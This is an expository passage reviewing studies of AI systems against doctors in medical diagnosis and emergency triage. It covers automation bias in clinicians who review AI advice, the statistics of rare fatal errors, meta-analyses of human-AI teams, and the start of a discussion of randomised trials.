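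Many proposals would instead match the amount of oversight to the danger. *Balancing Innovation and Control* recommends human review for high-stakes uses, including diagnosis, triage and treatment, and less for the rest. *Beyond autonomy* likewise reserves autonomy for low-risk, high-volume classification. This is a sensible rule for new and poorly tested systems, because an undetected fault does more harm where the stakes are high. But even when a decision is dangerous, a doctor may be unable to spot the AI's mistakes or may not have time to look for them. Read literally, a rule that every high-stakes treatment decision needs a clinician's approval would apply to the fully automatic defibrillator, and patients would die waiting for that approval.

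## Tests of AI against doctors on written and simulated cases

The value of having a doctor check the AI depends on how often each is wrong. Most figures on this, including many in the JAMA essay, come from tests that put no patient at risk. In these tests, researchers give an AI and some doctors the same cases and count how many each gets right.

### How researchers build a test

Written test cases, called vignettes, can come from a teaching collection, a journal's series of puzzling patients, or hospital records. Clinicians can also write them for the test. Journal cases have a firm answer, but editors choose them because they are unusual. Hospital records are closer to ordinary work, but they omit anything the treating doctors saw and did not write down.

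Researchers decide how much of the case the AI and the doctors see at the start. In the simplest design, both read the whole case at once, so neither has to choose which questions to ask or which tests to order. In a stepwise design, both start with a line or two and must request everything else.

Grading takes judgement because two people can describe one disease in different words. Physicians usually do it, though some teams now use an LLM and check a sample of its grades. Ideally the graders are blinded to whether a person or a machine wrote each answer, because their opinion of AI could affect the scores.

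### OpenAI's o1 against physicians

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports six experiments. Five tested o1-preview, an LLM that OpenAI released in September 2024, on vignettes. The sixth tested the full o1 model, released that December, on the charts of emergency patients.

On 143 puzzling cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. It did about as well on cases published after its training data ended, so memorised answers probably do not explain the score. When asked which test to order next, it chose correctly in 87.5% of 136 cases and chose an unhelpful test in 1.5%.

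The largest lead for o1-preview was on five cases about treatment and other next steps, where its median score was 89%. Physicians scored 34% with their usual resources and 41% with help from GPT-4, an older LLM. On six previously unpublished diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 97% and physicians 74%, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. In a fifth set, on estimating the probability of disease before and after a test, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, and its estimates varied less than those of 553 clinicians. The physicians' scores in these comparisons came from earlier studies of the same cases.

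A test on 20 teaching cases is more relevant to life-threatening decisions. Graders gave o1-preview full marks for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians. They also counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must consider at the outset, the models and doctors listed. o1-preview listed a median of 92%, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, senior physicians or trainees. Only 18 cases were usable for this comparison, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

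The emergency experiment comes closest to real decisions. The team's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes randomly selecting patients admitted from the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to a medical ward or intensive care. The published results cover 76 of them. At three points in each patient's care, o1, the LLM GPT-4o and two internal medicine specialists read the same text from the chart and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians had already settled each patient's final diagnosis from the full record, including later visits. They then graded the lists, which software had reduced to plain disease names. The blinding worked, since one grader could not tell who had written the list 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%.

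The table gives the share of the 76 patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

| Point of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, with a nurse's notes | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI's lead was widest when patients arrived, when there is the least information and the most urgency. At that point it was right about 51 patients, nine more than the better physician. By the time patients were admitted, its lead over that physician had shrunk to two patients.

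This is good evidence that a 2024 model could offer a useful second opinion from a chart, but the test had several limits. The physicians were not emergency specialists. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted, so the test did not cover the person with chest pain whom a doctor might wrongly send home. The text at the two later points included the treating doctors' own reasoning, which the model and the physicians could both use. A list of diagnoses counted as a success even if the right disease came fifth, but that helps a patient with a clot in the lung only if someone then orders the scan. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions are often less about naming the disease than about how urgently to see patients, where to send them and what to do immediately.

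### MIRA, an AI that gathers its own facts

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes MIRA, a system that has to ask for the facts of a case instead of being given them. Working in a simulated hospital record, it starts from the main complaint, questions a simulated patient by chat, orders blood tests and scans, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, schedules operations and admits the patient. MIRA runs on GPT-4o and uses o1-preview for planning; both models date from 2024.

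The cases came from 574 real patients treated at the same Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Each had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung). A second LLM played the patient, using the history in the hospital's notes. A physician reviewed 933 of its conversations and found none in which it revealed the diagnosis.

Four specialists from a German university hospital split 311 of the cases between them, using the same simulated patient and tests as MIRA. They made the right diagnosis in 78.1%, compared with 87.8% for MIRA. A second group of six doctors, four of them still in training, was right in 71.1%. MIRA's lead over the specialists was large for pancreatitis (95.2% against 78.6%) and slight for pulmonary embolism. An LLM graded the diagnoses, and a blinded physician who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with 96.5% of them.

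Some of that gap may come from the simulation. Hospitals usually let doctors order blood tests in standard bundles, but the team left these out to make the task harder, so the specialists had to choose from 246 separate tests. They requested 28.3% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, while MIRA requested 51.1%. Selecting tests one at a time can tire a doctor but not a program, and the specialists may have got some answers wrong because they lacked results they hadn't requested.

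A more important limitation is that the team kept only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department matched the one at discharge, partly to exclude people whose disease was not yet detectable. This also excluded patients whom the original doctors first misdiagnosed, who have the most to gain from a second opinion. The study therefore shows that MIRA can recognise eight fairly common diseases when the evidence is available, but not that it would catch diagnoses that doctors miss.

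MIRA also made treatment decisions. A physician who reviewed its plans for 56 patients found no serious drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsafe for the kidneys, although 11 of the 468 prescriptions had the wrong dose and 15 the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of an injection. In a separate test with 80 constructed cases, it admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed, along with nine of the 42 who could have gone home. Erring towards admission is probably right, though the extra patients would strain a full hospital. The computational biologist Alfonso Valencia, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), stresses that MIRA is a research development, not a system in use in hospitals.

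### Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator

The widest gap between AI and doctors comes from a Microsoft study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into puzzles to be solved step by step. Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator has one LLM, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, play five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks for consistency.

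Another LLM held the case file and revealed only what the player asked for. If the player ordered a test missing from the file, the LLM invented a plausible result. In early trials it had replied "not available", from which players could infer that they were on the wrong track. MIRA's simulation had this weakness because it returned "N/A" for tests the real patient never had (Kather 2026, supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*).

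At its most accurate setting, the Orchestrator solved 85.5% of the 304 cases and spent an average of $7,184 on tests and visits. A cheaper setting solved 79.9% for about $2,400. Twenty-one doctors tried the 56 most recent cases and solved 19.9%, at an average of $2,963. The best doctor solved 41%. The AI's percentages cover all 304 cases, but this does not exaggerate its lead, because AI systems tended to do better on the 56. o3 alone solved 78.6% for $7,850, so the main benefit of the five roles was lower spending.

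The doctors' score of 19.9% is a poor guide to how often patients get the right diagnosis. All 21 doctors were generalists, and they worked without colleagues, books or the internet. The researchers had good reason to ban searching, since the answers are online, but a family doctor with a baffling patient would look things up and refer the patient to a specialist. The test compared an AI with what one generalist can remember, on cases chosen for their difficulty. Every patient also had a condition to diagnose, so the test could not measure false alarms. A system that readily suspects rare diseases would do well on it, but might send many healthy people for needless biopsies.

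### Can chatbots recognise an emergency?

For someone at home, the life-threatening decision may be whether to go to hospital. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 vignettes in 16 variations each, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. It had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers.

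The chatbot underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). Twenty-eight of these concerned a worsening asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. In one asthma case, it identified a rise in carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It did not underestimate the urgency in any of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. It seems to recognise textbook emergencies but do worse when the danger depends on how the illness is likely to progress.

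The 52% figure rests on just four vignettes, two for each disease, and it is unstable. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the same vignettes on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original question format, the models under-rated the urgency in 17% of responses, all for the asthma patient whose vignette gave symptoms but no measurements. The rate was 50% when the team rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the effect was reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro always recommended the emergency department when it could write freely, but never chose it in 25 attempts when it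 had to pick a letter.

Many of the free-text answers counted as failures told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as high blood sugar. A physician on the team reviewed two examples and thought the advice acceptable in both. The 52% figure is therefore a bad estimate of how often chatbots endanger people. But the models had trouble with the asthma vignette without measurements in every format, and a patient told to see someone "today" may wait until evening while their breathing gets worse.

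Newer models have also under-rated serious breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-rated them in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Results differ by specialty. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six LLMs averaged 89% on 50 vignettes and generally recognised the emergencies. But half the vignettes were emergencies, so a program that always answered "go to the emergency department" would have caught them all and scored 50%.

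*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 responses in which chatbots under-rated a psychiatric emergency, all with high confidence. The chatbots expressed high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings, so a hospital could not use that confidence to decide which cases to pass to a doctor.

A chatbot's triage error rate means little without the human error rate for comparison. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence* compared nurses' and two chatbots' ratings of children's urgency with physicians' ratings. Nurses matched the physicians 53.1% of the time, ChatGPT-4o 76.1% and Grok 3 47.0%. The physicians' ratings could be wrong, but the two chatbots' results differed too much to support a general conclusion about AI triage.

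Stronger models have since replaced all of these, including ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The gain from one model to the next can be large. On 70 of the journal cases in the Science study, GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis or a very close one 72.9% of the time, while o1-preview did so 88.6% of the time. Progress may be less consistent on the dangerous diagnoses, where o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4.

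### Rare fatal errors

An AI can have excellent average accuracy and still make an occasional mistake that kills. Suppose it makes a fatal error in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it makes none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If no fatal errors occur in *n* cases, the true fatal error rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

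MIRA had a clean record on serious drug dangers in 56 patients, but its true error rate could still be as high as 3/56, or about 5%. Despite its 38 correct admissions, it could wrongly send home up to 8% of patients who need a bed. Even a perfect score on all 311 comparison cases would not have ruled out a fatal error in about one case in 100. That rate would mean 500 deaths a year in an emergency department that sees 50,000 people annually. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a fatal error, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

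The cases also have to be independent. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct responses to textbook emergencies would give a ceiling of 2.3% if the cases were independent, but they are variations on four emergencies. If the chatbot responds the same way to every version of an emergency, *n* is effectively 4. The approximation is inaccurate for such a small number, and the exact formula gives a ceiling of 53%.

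Testing more ordinary patients is an inefficient way to find these errors, because 3,000 people with chest pain would include very few with a torn aorta. Researchers could instead collect several hundred past cases of torn aorta, particularly those that doctors first mistook for something else, and count how many the AI misses. They would also need many patients without one, because an AI that suspected a torn aorta in everyone would miss none.

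### What written cases leave out

Text leaves out most of what a doctor learns by looking at and touching a patient. Brodeur and colleagues point out that their study did not test the AI or the doctors on signs such as how distressed a patient sounds. MIRA could request examination findings, but a doctor had made and recorded them. This gap matters a great deal in stroke, where someone has to notice that an arm is weak or a face droops, and less for an AI that only reads a scan.

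Written cases are also clearer than real ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that the triage vignettes give exact durations and numbers of inhaler puffs, while real patients describe sensations vaguely and dwell on irrelevant details. MIRA's simulated patient almost never departed from the notes. When Ferber and colleagues varied the patient, for example by making them anxious or convinced that they were healthy, accuracy fell by 1 to 10 percentage points. The largest drop followed a change in the patient's sex, but it was not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. None of these variations included a mislabelled blood sample or another patient's scan, although such mistakes happen in hospitals.

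Vignettes can also underrate AI, because a chatbot that has to answer at once cannot ask questions. In the triage experiment, 60% of the free-form answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. In a real conversation, the patient could reply and the advice could change. A fairer test would script the patient's answers in advance and grade only the final recommendation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment in the field.

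These tests also cannot measure outcomes, because the AI's answers did not affect anyone's care. In the Boston emergency room, o1 identified the illness on arrival in nine more patients than the better physician did. But the doctors treating those patients never saw its lists, and they may have given the right treatment anyway.

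## Experiments on how doctors respond to AI advice

An AI's diagnosis helps or harms a patient only if a doctor accepts it. Several teams have therefore given doctors an AI's answers to test cases and measured how the doctors' own answers changed. In the sign-off condition, automation bias lowers *c*, the share of AI errors that doctors catch. Under-reliance, or rejecting good advice, raises *o*, the share of correct AI outputs that doctors override.

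### Errors planted on purpose

Good AI systems make few mistakes, so researchers studying how doctors respond to AI mistakes usually introduce some deliberately. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast images on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

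AI systems used in hospitals make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient depended on these ratings, so the experiment cannot show how often AI misleads radiologists at work. But it suggests that long experience reduces automation bias and does not remove it.

An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez cites, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But if sepsis alerts have a similar effect, a patient the alert misses may be worse off than on a ward with no alert.

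In another experiment, the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### The trial of doctors trained in AI

An LLM gives reasons along with its answer, which might help a doctor spot a mistake or might make the mistake more convincing. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested this in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later appeared in the journal NEJM AI. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their output.

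Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to then graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The error-free group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the other group did so in 76.1%.

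The average scores differ by 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). An adjusted difference is an estimate of how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in certain other ways. Researchers commonly adjust for factors such as the doctors' experience and the difficulty of each case. With only 22 doctors on each side, chance can easily put more of the strong diagnosticians in one group. If more of them were in the group that saw errors, their skill would have hidden part of the harm, and adjusting for it would widen the gap. Adjustment also widened the gap in top diagnoses, from 14.4 points to 18.3.

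Both figures are also averages over all six vignettes, only three of which had planted errors. If those errors didn't affect doctors' scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the flawed ones by an average of about 28 points.

However, some of that loss may come from lacking correct advice rather than from being misled by wrong advice. The comparison group had correct advice and no group worked without AI, so the trial can't separate doctors who abandoned a right answer because of the AI from doctors who would have been wrong anyway. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes evidence of actual harm from a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a right decision much more likely, but wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the professionals' baseline. Because every doctor in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training, the trial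 shows that the training did not prevent automation bias, but it can't show whether the training reduced it.

### Are experienced doctors easier to mislead?

The epidemiologist Massimo Ciccozzi and his colleague Francesco Branda discussed the trial in a letter to NEJM AI. Ciccozzi told the Italian news agency LaPresse that doctors with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable than younger ones. Branda added that training sometimes makes doctors less vigilant by making them feel competent.

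The trial's abstract contains no results by experience, and a trial without untrained doctors cannot support the claim about training. Even if the full data do show a difference by experience, two or three people could have produced it, because the comparison would split only 22 doctors into two groups. Other studies suggest the opposite. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI outputs more often. Senior doctors may still prove more vulnerable to fluent text than to a score on an image, but hospitals have no good reason yet to prefer juniors as checkers.

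### A traffic light for AI advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked on six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One randomly chosen group also received a "nudge", a prompt that steers people without limiting their choices. These doctors were first shown how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests, to give them realistic expectations. Then, for each case, they saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers calculated by averaging the output of three LLMs from different families.

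Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be anything from trivial to large. Because the trial tested the notice and the traffic light together, it is unclear whether the notice had any effect.

A bigger doubt is that the errors were planted. When a researcher writes a mistake into an AI's answer, the other LLMs would probably not have made the same mistake, so they can recognise it fairly easily. But LLMs learn from much the same text, so they may share the mistakes they make on their own. The light would then be green, and the doctor would trust the wrong answer more. The trial therefore probably overstates how well the method would work against ChatGPT's own errors, and the obvious next experiment is to repeat it with a collection of those. If three other models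 can reliably detect an error, a hospital could also withhold the recommendation from the doctor instead of showing it with a red light.

### Good advice that doctors ignore

Under-reliance has had less attention, although it may explain the best-known result in this field. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial with 50 American doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 were fully trained and 24 were residents, who are still in specialist training, and each had an hour for up to six vignettes. Some had GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources.

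This trial is the source of the JAMA essay's comparison of GPT-4 alone (92%) with doctors using it (76%). Doctors without GPT-4 scored 74%, and the adjusted difference of two points between the two groups was not statistically significant. Goh's team suggested that the doctors may have benefited so little because they asked GPT-4 poor questions, held on to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

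Later experiments have been more encouraging. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors in a 2025 trial scored higher on patient management decisions when they used GPT-4, though they took longer and did not automatically beat GPT-4 alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused Goh's vignettes and scoring scheme in 2024–25, but gave doctors a specially instructed version of GPT-4 that analysed each case independently, compared its analysis with the doctor's, and pointed out where they disagreed. Doctors using it scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources.

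Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to this design, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. The design probably mattered, but the participants also differed. In Goh's trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in Everett's.

How an AI explains its answer can also affect whether doctors use it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several explanation formats in a radiology experiment. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning raised doctors' accuracy by 12.2 points over working without an LLM. The standard answer added 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses added 2.5, but neither was clearly better than no LLM. Doctors can check each step of the reasoning, whereas they can only accept or reject a diagnosis given without it.

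Specialists may have less to gain from AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists in blood disease. The specialists may have ignored good suggestions, which would be under-reliance, or they may already have thought of them.

### Who should answer first

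Everett and colleagues' trial compared doctors who saw the AI's answer before giving their own with doctors who saw it afterward. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's answer first, and 43 answered first and then revised their answer after seeing the AI's. The AI-first group scored 85% and the doctor-first group 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

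The 75% figure for conventional resources comes from the doctor-first group's initial answers, not from a separate set of doctors. Some of that group's improvement may therefore come from reconsidering the cases. After doctors saw the AI's answer, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12.

The order also changed what the AI produced. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3% of another 29 cases in which the AI went first. Its instructions were to disregard the doctor's answer while forming its own, but it was sometimes influenced anyway. The AI's second opinion is less useful when it has seen the doctor's answer, because agreement no longer shows that they reached the same conclusion independently.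 Hospitals could avoid this by having the AI record its answer before it receives the doctor's.

A large dermatology study gave less favourable results for showing the AI's answer first. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Xu, Duhaime and colleagues tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians with a diagnostic AI and several kinds of explanation. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that when the AI gave a wrong answer with a convincing explanation, the physicians' accuracy held steady, while the public's fell by about 21%. It also reports that medical students deferred to wrong answers more than experienced doctors did. However, physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if an LLM had written the explanation.

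These findings are compatible, because doctors who defer more to an AI adopt more of its correct answers as well as more of its errors. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor alone is right 75% of the time, whether or not the AI is. Only the AI is right in 225 cases, and only the doctor is right in 75. A doctor who answers before seeing the AI's answer might then switch to it in 60% of these disagreements. The doctor would correct 135 wrong answers and abandon 45 right ones, ending with 840 correct cases. If seeing the AI's answer first raises the rate to 80%, the doctor corrects 180 and abandons 60, ending with 870. Accuracy is then three percentage points higher, but the AI has led the doctor into a third more errors.

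The extra deference helps only because this AI is more accurate than the doctor. If it were right in just 700 cases, perhaps because a hospital had changed its scanners, the AI would be right in 175 disagreements and the doctor in 225. Raising deference from 60% to 80% would then reduce correct cases from 720 to 710. Neither trial can show how large this danger is with a real system, because Everett and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy and the dermatology study did not involve emergencies.

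So the better order depends on the doctor's role. If a hospital has good evidence that an AI is more accurate than its doctors and mainly wants them to use it, AI-first seems preferable. Doctor-first is safer if the doctor is there to catch the AI's mistakes, and most emergencies leave enough time for it. In Everett's trial it took about a minute longer per case, which would matter in a cardiac arrest but seldom in suspected sepsis.

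### Measured rates in the sign-off condition

Few experiments report both how often doctors catch an AI's errors and how often they reject its correct answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the answer from CORA, an LLM-based system, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They could then change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

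CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of those, the doctor had initially been right, and kept the right answer 31 times. In the other 44, the doctor had also been wrong and never found the right answer. The doctors therefore caught 31 of the 92 errors, or 34%. CORA was right in the remaining 644 decisions. The doctor had initially been wrong in 171 of them and did not adopt CORA's answer in 61. In six more, the doctor abandoned a right answer even though CORA had given the same one. The doctors therefore rejected 67 of CORA's 644 correct answers, or 10%.

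The mammography experiment gives comparable figures for how often radiologists caught an error (chose the right rating despite a wrong suggestion) and how often they wrongly overrode the AI (chose a wrong rating despite a right suggestion). The table applies the sign-off condition to both experiments.

| Per 1,000 decisions | *e* | *c* | *o* | Errors, AI alone | Errors with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
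| Mammography, least experienced | 30% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 300 | 383 |
| Mammography, moderately experienced | 30% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 300 | 357 |
| Mammography, most experienced | 30% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 300 | 287 |
| Dermatology questions | 12.5% | 33.7% | 10.4% | 125 | 174 |

Doctors did better than the AI in only one of the four rows, where the most experienced radiologists checked an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. Dermatologists would fall further behind a more accurate AI unless they learned to override it less. Running on GPT-5, CORA answered 93% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly. If doctors responded to its answers as they did in the experiment, errors would rise from the AI's 70 per 1,000 to about 143.

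The dermatologists made more errors than CORA mainly because they rejected so many of its correct answers, not because of automation bias. Even if they had kept all 48 of their own right answers on questions that CORA got wrong, they would have finished with 111 errors, compared with CORA's 92. Warnings to distrust AI could lead doctors to reject even more correct answers. Vigilance also would not have corrected half of CORA's errors, because the doctor got those questions wrong without help.

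These rates come from tests that differ a good deal from sign-off in a hospital. The dermatologists were revising exam answers, not approving treatment, and neighbouring ratings on the mammography scale can lead to the same care. A doctor at the bedside may also know something the AI does not. But the figures show that doctors' checks can fail the condition by a wide margin, even when doctors do better with AI than without it.

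The dermatologists were more willing to accept CORA's advice, good or bad, when they thought a citation supported it. They adopted a correct answer in 93 of 121 cases when they thought at least one cited passage supported it, compared with 17 of 50 when they saw no support. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions might account for part of the difference. A doctor in a hurry may not notice when a passage concerns the right disease or drug but doesn't establish that the answer is correct.

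### What the meta-analyses add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that the JAMA essay cites, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it expresses each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners alone by 0.23. Compared with the better partner alone, teaming up raised performance by 0.46 when that partner was the human and lowered it by 0.54 when it was the AI.

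Two tasks in one of the pooled papers illustrate the pattern. An AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people did so with 55%, but people using the AI reached only 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If that holds in medicine, doctors lose the ability to check an AI once it becomes better than they are, unless they have information it lacks.

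Most of those experiments involved neither doctors nor LLMs. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of clinicians using LLMs and found only ten that were eligible. Two of the ten measured combined scores for diagnosis and management, which averaged 4.9 points higher with an LLM, compared with the seven-point gain in the 52 clinical studies that Gupta described in the Hindustan Times. But on Wang's figures, a new study's result would likely fall between 32 points worse and 41 points better, so the average is of little use for predicting the effect in a particular hospital.

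The experiments may underrate what doctors could achieve with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's meta-analysis. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session without learning which answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback on outcomes. When people had AI explanations but no feedback, human–AI teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. With both explanations and feedback, teams did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no benefit. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result.

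Emergency doctors often work without such feedback too. A doctor who overrides an AI's warning and sends home a patient with chest pain may never hear that another hospital admitted the patient the next day. A hospital that tracks overrides to see whether sign-off helps could also tell each doctor how their own overrides turned out.

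## Randomised trials in patient care

In those experiments, the doctors' answers did not affect any patient's treatment. To learn whether AI changes patients' outcomes, researchers have to use it in the care of some patients but not others and compare the two groups.

### Why randomise, and what to count

Hospitals that buy AI may differ from those that don't, and a hospital that compares its results before and after buying AI has usually changed other things in the meantime. Randomisation deals with both problems. If chance decides who gets the AI, the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. A difference in results that is too large to be luck then probably comes from the AI.

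Randomising patients one by one is often impractical, because a doctor who learns something from the AI's advice on one patient may apply it to the next. In those cases, researchers randomise clusters, such as doctors, shifts or whole hospitals. Cluster trials need more patients, because patients treated by the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

Most trials of medical AI count a surrogate outcome, meaning a measure such as polyps found or minutes to treatment that stands in for what matters to patients, such as deaths avoided. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, reviewed the 88 randomised trials published by April 2024 and found none whose main aim was to reduce deaths. A standard approximation for the size of a trial shows why. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

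*n* ≈ 16 · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

patients, where *p* is the average rate of the outcome in the two groups and *d* is the difference between them. Showing that AI cuts deaths from 4% to 3% takes about 5,400 patients in each group. If deaths are ten times rarer and fall from 0.4% to 0.3%, it takes about 56,000.

### Breast screening in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries struggle to find enough radiologists to do this. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomised 105,934 Swedish women to this double reading or to screening in which AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

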